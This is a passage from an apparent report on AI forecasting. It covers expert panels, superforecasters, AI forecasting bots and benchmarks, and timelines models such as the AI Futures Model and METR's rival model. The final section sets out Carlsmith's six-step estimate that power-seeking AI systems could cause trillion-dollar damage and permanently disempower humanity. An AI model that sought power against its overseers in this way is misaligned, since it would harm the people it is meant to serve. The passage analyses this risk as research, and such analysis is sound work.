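Asking each person for several values lets an analyst separate how unsure individuals are from how much they disagree with each other. Murphy and colleagues found that individual uncertainty accounts for 49% of the total variation in experts' forecasts and disagreement between experts for 51%.

In a simplified example of an even split, two experts forecast a benchmark score. One expects 40% and the other 70%, each with a standard deviation of 15 points. The variance within each forecast is 15², or 225. The experts' central values are each 15 points from their average of 55%, so the variance between them is also 225. The pooled forecast has a variance of 450, half from each source, and a standard deviation of about 21 points.

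If the two experts argued until they both expected 55%, the standard deviation would fall from 21 points to 15, a drop of only about 30%. The rest of the spread would remain because each expert is unsure. Even if experts eventually settle on a date, planners should not expect it to be precise.

#### How members changed in nine months

LEAP asked members in its first wave, in summer 2025, how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is a technology of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans. Members divided 100% among the levels, and the expected level is the average weighted by those probabilities,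 so someone who gives 50% to level 7 and 50% to level 8 has an expected level of 7.5.

The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, and compared the answers of people who took part both times.

| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

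Changes in who replied can't explain these movements, though they might explain differences between waves of the ESPAI. The experts' shift is equivalent to each of them moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. The share of experts giving level 8 their highest probability also rose from 38% to 53% by Wave 8. The superforecasters moved twice as far, and the gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17 without any organised debate. Nine months of news about AI may have reduced disagreement more than months of argument did in the XPT, although forecasts of AI's importance are easier to reconcile than forecasts of extinction.

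Individual changes were less orderly than the averages. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. Some of those who fell probably had good reasons, but others may have failed to reproduce a judgement they had made nine months earlier. The institute could measure this noise by repeating a few questions after two or three weeks, when little has happened to change anyone's mind.

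The comparison also covers only the 264 of the panel's 399 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, and they may be the ones most interested in AI.

### Credentials or a forecasting record

Organisers have to decide whether to trust people who know the subject or people who have forecast well. In the XPT, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Combining the two medians gives 1.7% with a simple average and 1.1% with the geometric mean of odds, so the choice of averaging formula (section 4) matters much less here than the choice of people.

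The case for superforecasters rests on evidence that they answer some kinds of forecasting questions better than most people. Murphy and colleagues use the term for people who finished in the top 2% in a year of a geopolitical tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or who were highly accurate on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Their advantage lasted several years, so it wasn't just luck. But most of those questions closed within months, and someone who is good at estimating whether a government will fall by December may have no special skill at judging an unprecedented technology decades ahead.

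Experts know the technology, but some presumably chose to work on existential risk because they already thought the danger was high, so their agreement that it is high is weaker evidence than it seems. The XPT's organisers recruited partly through organisations that work on such risks, and 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. LEAP partly avoids this problem by choosing prominent people from several professions, whatever they think of the risk.

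The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

The choice between superforecasters and experts matters less for ordinary questions about AI. In LEAP's first three waves, the two groups' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable 69% of the time. When they differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. For example, the median superforecaster predicted that driverless cars would provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, compared with the median expert's 20%. But by the eighth wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years before the median expert did.

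A panel should therefore include both groups, publish their forecasts separately, and score everyone on short-range questions about AI, so that the organisers can later give more weight to members with better records. The organisers would need to recruit extra experts at the start, given how many dropped out of the XPT.

### AI systems as forecasters

An AI forecaster is usually a language model inside a larger program that finds information for it. The company Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, retrieves recent material and filters it for relevance. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and gives a final probability. Metaculus runs simpler bots that receive a news summary and a prompt. Before answering, they must write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario each for "yes" and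 "no". Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites an estimate by Metaculus that a good forecasting program helps as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

An AI forecasting system can do research that no panel would have time for. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, explains why he no longer thinks AI is far behind people. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. De Neufville had thought AI's poorer judgement would hold it back, but he now believes people often use judgement because detailed analysis would take them too long. He still sees AI forecasters misapply probability, rely too heavily on their own reasoning and miss connections.

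#### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Its dataset questions come from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics, and its market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters were ahead by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress, and extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026.

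*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that accuracy is equal, and the institute noted that its human forecasts dated from 2024. The newest systems had answered entirely different questions from the superforecasters, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

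Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its points are sound. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters worked mostly alone in July 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to their usual method. It also argues that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions.

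Superforecasters on LEAP had raised similar doubts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who noted that the institute tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one of them will eventually beat the human score by chance.

The most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows them the current price for market questions, and Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared forecasters with the prices themselves. Of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August 2026, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A program that repeated the price would have done about as well as either, so a high score on these questions is poor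 evidence of independent judgement in people or machines.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times comparison on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. A week before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters gave it a 100% probability, while the market was in the low 90s. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because a correct 92% forecast has a Brier score of 0.0064, barely worse than a perfect 0, and a 100% forecast would have received the worst possible score if the cut hadn't happened.

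#### A test against current human forecasts

Metaculus avoids two of these problems. Its tournaments compare bots with professional forecasters who answer the same questions in the same season, and it hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The table shows the average score of a team of the best bots against a team of ten professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

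| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' large lead over bots in these contests, which Good Judgment had pointed to, has almost disappeared. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that the latest difference was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Given these results and those from ForecastBench, it is reasonable to treat the best AI systems as roughly equal to top human forecasters on questions that resolve within months.

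Including weak forecasters in a panel can make its combined forecast less accurate. In Metaculus's results, the weaker bots had this effect on a team of all 274 bots, which scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten.

#### Where AI forecasters remain untested

Forecasts of advanced AI often involve kinds of questions that these contests leave out. Alexander (2026) discusses several in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, after talking to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute.

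About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did much worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. A conditional forecast might give the chance of a stock market crash if a given party wins an election. The researchers believed that AI was still behind top superforecasters, and they were preparing a new test.

Causal questions are even harder. A weak economy can make both a crash and an opposition win more likely, so a forecast of a crash conditional on an opposition win doesn't show what the win itself would cause. An AI system could try to separate cause from correlation by forecasting every combination of the relevant conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. Nobody can rerun an election to check the answer, so the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved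 game, change one thing and see what follows.

AI progress is another weak point. Alexander writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. OpenAI published a solution to one in September. Some experts Alexander spoke to didn't think this showed a general problem, since even good forecasters will sometimes be surprised. But an AI system's good record on elections and interest rates is not yet a reason to trust it as much on the date of AGI. Nobody can score its forecasts of extinction by 2100 in time to learn from them, which is also true of the XPT participants' forecasts.

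## Building a timelines model whose assumptions others can change

A superforecaster can explain why they give AGI, say, a 20% chance of arriving by 2035, but nobody else can recalculate that figure when chips get cheaper. With a published timelines model, anyone who disagrees with the modeller's range for an input can replace it and see how much the forecast changes.

### Compute required and compute affordable

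Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft presents a timelines model whose assumptions others can change. The model is based on "compute", the amount of calculation that goes into training an AI system. Cotra used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, and also estimated how much a developer could afford in each future year. In the model, transformative AI becomes feasible once a developer can afford enough compute to train it.

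According to the AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec had already used a comparison with the brain in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Moravec looked at how many operations per second the brain performs, while Cotra estimated the compute needed for training and also allowed for better algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result with half the compute helps a developer as much as doubling the compute would. Modellers multiply the two kinds of gain and call the result effective compute.

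An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a probability. Suppose a modeller thinks there is a 30% chance that 10³⁰ calculations would have been enough to reach the milestone with the algorithms of 2020, and a 50% chance that 10³² would. Algorithms become ten times as efficient every decade, so each calculation in 2040 does the work of 100 in 2020. The largest affordable training run in 2040 is 10²⁹ calculations, which is equivalent to 10³¹ with 2020 algorithms. This is halfway between the modeller's two amounts in powers of ten, so the chance that the milestone is feasible by 2040 is about 40%. Repeating these steps for every year gives the whole curve.

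Cotra released the model as Python code, and Ought connected it to Elicit so that readers could see other people's values for individual inputs. Commenting on the release, Kokotajlo compared the framework to a climate model and thought people should adapt it to their own views instead of averaging its date with dates from other methods. For example, someone who expected a shortage of training data to slow AI progress could raise the compute requirement and make it fall only as fast as data collection improves. But a "compute requirement" adjusted this way is hard to check against measurements of compute, because it represents a shortage of data.

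Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy extended the approach in the Full Takeoff Model, in which AI speeds up AI research as it automates more of the work. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where readers can enter their own values. With Davidson's settings, the model originally gave 2040 as the date for AGI. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that with newer data the model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

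An adjustable model can still rest on guesses. One input to Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* depends on how quickly trained judges can tell real text from text written by AI. Epoch had no reliable data on this, so it polled its own staff and turned the answers into a range with a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. The 85th percentile is about 30 times the 15th, so the input is much less certain than the decimals make it look.

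Users can also choose settings for which a model does not work. Epoch AI warns that GATE, its economic model of AI automation, gives unreliable predictions for some settings because the software fails to find the right solution. Epoch suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result persists.

### From input ranges to a forecast distribution

By 2025 the AI Futures Project considered AI's own test results better evidence than comparisons with the brain. The first version of its AI Futures Model starts from METR's measurements of AI's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. A stripped-down version needs only three inputs:

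months to milestone = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / present horizon).

The logarithm is the number of times the horizon has to double. Suppose the present horizon is 3 hours and the milestone requires 2,000 hours, about a working year. The horizon has to grow 667-fold, which takes 9.4 doublings. If each doubling takes 4 months, the milestone is about 38 months away. If the milestone requires 6,000 hours and each doubling takes 5.5 months, it is about 60 months away.

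A modeller who is unsure of both inputs can calculate the date for several combinations.

| Required horizon | 4-month doubling | 5.5-month doubling | 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 hours | 31 months | 42 months | 54 months |
| 2,000 hours | 38 months | 52 months | 66 months |
| 6,000 hours | 44 months | 60 months | 77 months |

If all nine combinations are equally likely, the median is 52 months, and the chance of reaching the milestone within four years is 4 in 9, or 44%. Timelines models extend this calculation to more inputs and continuous ranges with the Monte Carlo method, which draws random values for the inputs in each of many runs. The share of runs that reach the milestone by a given year is the model's probability of reaching it by then. More runs reduce the random error in these probabilities but don't make the input ranges better supported.

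The modeller also has to decide whether the inputs are correlated. If slow doubling always goes with a high requirement and fast doubling with a low one, only three combinations in the table are possible, giving 31, 52 and 77 months. The median is unchanged, but the chance of reaching the milestone within 40 months rises from 22% to 33%.

The shape of the trend can matter more than either input. In the table, every doubling takes the same amount of time, so growth is exponential. The AI Futures Project thinks growth will probably be superexponential, with each doubling easier than the last. The next table compares the two assumptions, starting again from 3 hours and using a first doubling of 5.5 months.

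| Required horizon | Every doubling takes 5.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 32 months | 25 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 52 months | 35 months |
| 6,000 hours (three years) | 60 months | 38 months |
| 200,000 hours (a century) | 88 months | 45 months |
| Infinite | never | 55 months |

If the first doubling takes 5.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 55 months, because 5.5 + 4.95 + 4.46 + … = 5.5 / 0.1 = 55. On this assumption, AI can do coding tasks of any length before the exponential trend reaches tasks that take three years of work.

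### Three stages of the AI Futures Model

The full model replaces the fixed doubling time with a simulation of an AI company. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system that can replace the company's entire coding staff. The modeller chooses the time horizon that such a system would need, and the model converts this into a required amount of effective compute. The simulation then repeats a loop:

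1. The current level of effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do.
2. Human and AI coders, together with the compute available for experiments, determine how much research the company gets done.
3. The research improves the company's algorithms, though each further improvement is harder to find.
4. Better algorithms and more chips raise effective compute, and the loop starts again.

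The loop can bend the trend either way. Automation speeds up research, but growth in chips, investment and staff may slow down.

The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can do all AI research without people. Coding ability helps a company carry out experiments, but someone still has to choose good ones and learn from the results, a skill the AI Futures Project calls research taste. This stage is short if AI already has good taste when it masters coding, or if its taste improves quickly. A shortage of compute for experiments can lengthen it, no matter how fast coding gets.

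In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. The milestones include TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which is far better than the best people at those tasks. The model's estimates for these general abilities are very rough, because it mainly simulates AI research.

The speed of this stage depends largely on a race between two rates: AI's taste improves, and new ideas get harder to find. If taste wins, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without more chips. The project calculates the ratio of one doubling time to the previous one with its median inputs as

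2^(0.315 / 0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2,

where 0.315 measures how fast ideas get harder to find and 0.248 how fast taste improves. Each doubling therefore takes 20% longer. If the first takes 6 months, the next takes 7.2 and the one after that 8.6. But in 38% of the simulations the ratio is below 1. With a ratio of 0.7, the doublings take 6, 4.2 and 2.9 months, and infinitely many would fit into 20 months if nothing else got in the way.

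The project also linked some inputs, so taste tends to improve quickly in runs where coding does. A ratio of 0.7 or less occurs in 17% of all simulations, but roughly twice as often in those that reach superhuman coding in 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is right. If progress takes longer, companies will have more chips by the time AI can do the research, which could make the third stage faster.

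The project states that only some of the 33 parameters are grounded in data and that others are intuitive guesses. The most important ones combine data and intuition to varying degrees.

| Input | Evidence | What the modeller still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Present time horizon and doubling time | METR's tests | Whether the faster pace since 2024 will last |
| Growth of compute and research staff | Growth so far | When it will slow down, and by how much |
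| How much AI speeds up coding today | Staff surveys and a METR study, which disagree | Which to believe |
| How fast research taste improves | How quickly AI passed through the human range in other skills | Whether taste will follow the same pattern |
| Time horizon of an Automated Coder | Almost none | Whether it is a month or a century |
| How much easier each doubling gets | A short, noisy trend | Nearly everything |

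The measured inputs are mostly about the present, and the guesses are mostly about AI systems that don't exist yet. The last two rows have a large effect on the date. When Kokotajlo switched from superexponential to exponential growth and kept the other inputs fixed, the Automated Coder arrived five years later, in 2034. Even with exponential growth, it arrived in 2030 when the doubling time was about four months, which is closer to the recent pace.

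### New anchors in August 2026

In the August 2026 version of its timelines model, the AI Futures Project changed how it sets the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. Its reasons were that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does, and that people disagree strongly about whether the time horizon trend is superexponential. METR found that changing the assumption about the trend could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

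The measurements had weaknesses too. More skilled people tended to set the human times for METR's longer tasks, which makes short and long tasks hard to compare. The fitting method sometimes lowers a model's horizon when the model gets better at certain tasks. Longer tasks also cost far more to build and time, and Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have more or less given up by 2027, just when people would most want to know whether the trend was accelerating.

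The preferred replacement is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In its first-quarter update, the AI Futures Project had already said that a solid trend in uplift would be significantly better evidence than METR's trend. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the project extrapolates uplift minus 1. A simple version looks much like the time-horizon formula:

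months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The formula gives 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, which matches the May 2028 date from the project's simple web calculator in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The full model implies a required uplift of 32 in the median case, but using 32 in the formula adds less than four months. The choice of requirement therefore matters much less than it did with time horizons, where candidate requirements ranged from a month to a century.

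The value chosen for present uplift now matters more. METR's study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff produced an estimate of 4. With Kokotajlo's other two inputs unchanged, these values have very different implications.

| Present uplift | Months to Automated Coder |
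|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 |
| 1.2 | 33 |
| 2 | 21 |
| 4 | 13 |

This is still an improvement, because researchers can run more studies to measure today's uplift better, but they can't measure the time horizon of a system that doesn't exist.

The 5-month doubling time also mixes data with judgment. Anthropic's surveys suggest that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The project lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned a model that was ahead of the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. The project argues that the trend is still informative if staff always exaggerate by the same amount. But the first figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second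 is a geometric mean from a different survey, so some of the increase may come from comparing different people and different averages.

"Uplift" also needs a careful definition, because research includes work other than coding, so someone who produces eight times as much code hasn't become eight times as productive a researcher. METR (2026) estimates researcher uplift with a standard economic formula, Cobb–Douglas, which raises the increase in code to the power of the share of time spent coding. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with the rest, an eightfold increase in code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. A stricter assumption is that researchers need the same mix of code and other work as before. For the same output, coding then falls from half of the original working time to a sixteenth of it, while the other half stays the same, so the uplift is only about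 1.8.

The second new anchor is revenue. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project noted that leading AI companies' revenue of about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The August version links the leading company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which is currently rising by 15 points a year. The team expects slower growth and uses five- to sevenfold a year. Because the model ties revenue to capability rather than directly to time, slower construction of data centres would also slow revenue growth. But the modeller still has to guess what a company will earn when it first automates coding, and revenue also depends on things other than capability, such as the share of its compute a company uses to serve customers.

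Each forecaster weights the three anchors, and the model combines the resulting distributions in those proportions. All three forecasters give uplift the most weight. Kokotajlo was struck that his three anchors gave nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate studies would be, because the same person chose the inputs for all three anchors and they share the model's projections for compute and staff. The team acknowledges that it may have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift inputs. Sharing a model shows Kokotajlo and Lifland where they disagree, but commenters on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that their forecasts were not getting closer together.

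The team made two other corrections to the simulation. Earlier versions applied every improvement in algorithms immediately, although a company has to train a new model to benefit from it. Including the training time makes the third stage somewhat slower. The old code also calculated today's rate of progress as if AI gave researchers no help, which made the model's dates too early once AI began to help noticeably.

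### METR's model with eight parameters

METR's rival model, by Thomas Kwa, drops time horizons and research taste altogether. Its milestone is the automation of 99% of AI research and development, and it has two main equations. The first can be written as

*f* / (1 − *f*) = (*C* × *S* / *E*)^*v*.

Here *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, *C* is compute and *S* is the efficiency of algorithms, so *C* × *S* is effective compute. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *v* determines how quickly *f* rises as effective compute grows. *f* approaches 100% but never reaches it.

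The second equation gives the speed at which algorithms improve:

d*S*/d*t* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*).

*L* is the number of researchers. As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on the rest, so at 99% automation each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour. The exponent *α* reduces the benefit of extra labour. If *α* is 0.2, 100 times the labour multiplies progress by only about 2.5. The exponent *ζ* does the same for compute, and the higher *β* is, the faster improvements become harder to find.

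A rough calculation shows where the date comes from. Kwa assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026. At the midpoint, 37.5%, the ratio of automated to other tasks is 0.6. When AI can do 99% of the tasks, the ratio is 99, which is 165 times as high. Kwa gives 1/*v* a range of 1.5 to 4.2. At the midpoint, 2.85, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 165^2.85, or about 2 million. Compute is growing 2.6-fold a year and algorithms are improving fivefold a year, so effective compute is growing 13-fold a year. The increase therefore takes between five and six years, until late 2031. It would take three years if 1/*v* were 1.5, and more than eight if it were 4.2.

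The full simulation also includes slower growth in compute after 2029, the increasing difficulty of research, and AI's help to researchers. It draws each basic input separately from a triangular distribution, which peaks at a central value and falls in a straight line to zero at each end. The summary gives late 2032 as the median date for 99% automation, but a later passage gives mid-2032. The results are most sensitive to *β* and *v*, and the other inputs have only modest effects.

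| | AI Futures Model | METR's simpler model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 33 | 8 |
| Main milestone | All coding at an AI company | 99% of AI research and development |
| Can AI do every task? | Yes, eventually | No, the share only approaches 100% |
| Research taste | A separate skill | Not a separate skill |
| Random inputs | Some linked | Drawn independently |

Kwa argues for few parameters because people can then understand the model and see which inputs matter. With many parameters and little data, a modeller can also mistake noise in the data for a pattern. The AI Futures Project agrees that simpler is better, other things being equal, but argues that forecasters who leave out an important effect will just adjust for it by intuition afterwards, which is less transparent. The extra parameters in the project's model also let it estimate how fast AI improves after research is automated,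 which Kwa's model can't do.

The parameter counts, 8 against 33, exaggerate the difference between the models, because a simple model can contain fixed assumptions that aren't counted as parameters. The AI Futures Model has an adjustable ceiling for the share of coding tasks that AI could do, set by default at 105% so that the curve eventually passes 100%. Kwa finds 105% somewhat arbitrary and fixes the ceiling at 100%, but this is also an assumption. Kwa's inputs are no better measured, either. He describes them as educated guesses from other models and from asking around, and he built the model in about 15 hours. He would like to test it on earlier years, but AI automated so little research before 2025 that there is almost nothing to test it on.

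Kwa concludes that any reasonable timelines model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. The two models' similar dates show that a forecast in the early 2030s doesn't depend on all of the AI Futures Model's detail, or on superexponential growth. But Kwa derived his model from that one, and both extrapolate current growth in compute and algorithms, so their agreement is little evidence that this growth will continue.

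### titotal's critique and the reply

The AI Futures Model replaced an earlier model that AI Futures Project published with *AI 2027*. The earlier model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger system than the Automated Coder. In June 2025 titotal, the blogger and computational physicist who later analysed LEAP's wording, examined its equations and code. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, AI Futures Project rejected most of the criticism but admitted several errors, including one that had made the median nine months too early.

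titotal's main objection was to the shape of the curve. The model gave 45% of its weight to a superexponential trend in which each doubling took 10% less time, and the original code allowed no uncertainty about the 10%. titotal fitted two different curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's data. They matched the past about equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of only a few months. So the data could not justify choosing the first curve.

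The project agreed that many curves fit the data and that it had explained its choice poorly, but it defended superexponential growth on theoretical grounds. If AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, its time horizon, measured in human working time, will be infinite. An exponential trend never reaches infinity. Long tasks also depend on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI system that can manage a one-year project may need to learn little more to manage a two-year one.

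The first argument is a sound reason to expect acceleration at some point, but it doesn't show when the acceleration starts, and the forecast depends on how much there is in the next few years. Lifland tried to estimate this from his own experience of coding. His comparison of tasks lasting hours with tasks lasting weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less effort than the last, but comparing weeks with years implied 30%. He concluded that the curve was probably too aggressive for short tasks, but he found no better one that was equally simple, so he kept it, with a median reduction of 8% per doubling.

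titotal also pointed out that the date of the infinite horizon did not depend on the starting horizon. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and each one 10% shorter, it was always 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months away. Changing the present horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds made no difference.

The project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. There are about 36 doublings between 15 nanoseconds and 15 minutes. For the doubling time to be 4.5 months at 15 minutes, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would have to take about 16 years, and the infinite horizon would be more than 160 years away. This answers the objection in principle, but it means that a user can't safely change one of these inputs alone. That is a serious drawback in a model meant for other people to adjust,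 unless the software changes the other input automatically or warns the user.

The critique of the model's fit to the past exposed the most important error. titotal ran the model backwards, a check known as a backcast, and found that it implied AI tools had made research slower in 2022 than having no AI at all. The cause was the formula for AI's effect on research speed between the present, when the multiplier was 1.1, and the arrival of a superhuman coder, when it would be 8.5. Halfway there, the code used the geometric mean of the two multipliers:

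√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06.

Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the *extra* speed and then add 1:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87.

The mistake made the model greatly overstate AI's help in the middle of the forecast and pushed the multiplier below 1 in the backcast. After the correction, the superexponential curve matched past time horizons much better, and the exponential one matched them worse. The project admitted that the good match was partly luck, since it hadn't run this test before publishing.

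The project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Fixing all the problems they had found, along with a few smaller ones, moved the median in the time-horizon version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

The new model of December 2025 moved the date again. With median inputs and superexponential growth, the forecast for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. The project attributes about two of the five years to a lower estimate of how much AI helps with research before that point. Half of the reduction in that estimate came from correcting the formula above and half from choosing a less optimistic one. The old model also did not account for software improvements getting harder to find. Three other factors each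 added about a year: slower projected growth in compute and staff, the need for compute to run experiments, and new estimates of other inputs.

These changes to the model moved the team's forecasts more than new evidence about AI did. Random sampling can't capture uncertainty about the equations, because every run uses the same ones. The old model's distribution covered many input values but not the possibility that its formula for AI's help was wrong. Running several models with different equations would capture some of this uncertainty, if the modellers didn't copy one another's mistakes.

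Because the code was public, outsiders could look for such mistakes and test their own assumptions. In *The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, another commenter recalls setting the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious, without noticing the full extent of the problem titotal found.

titotal also thought the charts and technical appendices made the scenario look more rigorous than it was. One widely shared graph of time horizons did not come from the model at all. The project apologised and added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuition. In an interview for AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the timelines forecast had mainly explained the team's reasoning and had not determined the dates in the story, which would have taken a lot of work to change.

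The two sides still disagree about what people should do with such models. titotal argued that nobody should base life decisions on a model with neither strong theory nor a good fit to data, and recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The project replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone who enters law school and ignores AGI is in effect betting that it won't arrive soon enough to spoil the investment, and the project would rather make that bet with a flawed model and intuition than with intuition alone. A prospective law student could use the model and still follow titotal's advice by running it with both exponential and superexponential growth and choosing a plan that turns out tolerably in either case.

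## Estimating outcomes through conditional questions

The ESPAI and the XPT asked people directly for the chance of extinction, but an answer such as 5% doesn't show which beliefs produced it. A forecaster can instead list the steps that lead to an outcome and estimate the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. For three steps, the chance of the outcome is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

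The formula is exact, so any error comes from the choice of steps or from the probabilities.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied this method to the risk of people losing control of AI systems that seek power. He considered what he called APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. A catastrophe by 2070 requires each step in the table to occur, given the steps above it.

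| Step | What has to be true by 2070 | Chance, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
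| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power to such systems | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

The running product also gives the chance of less extreme outcomes. Carlsmith's numbers imply a 14% chance that the first four steps all happen, ending in a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He put the chance of disempowerment after that at only 40%, because he thought people might still regain control.

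Small changes to the probabilities of the premises can greatly change the final estimate. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 10 percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by 10 gives 1.8%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, the final estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also considered 5% slightly too low, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

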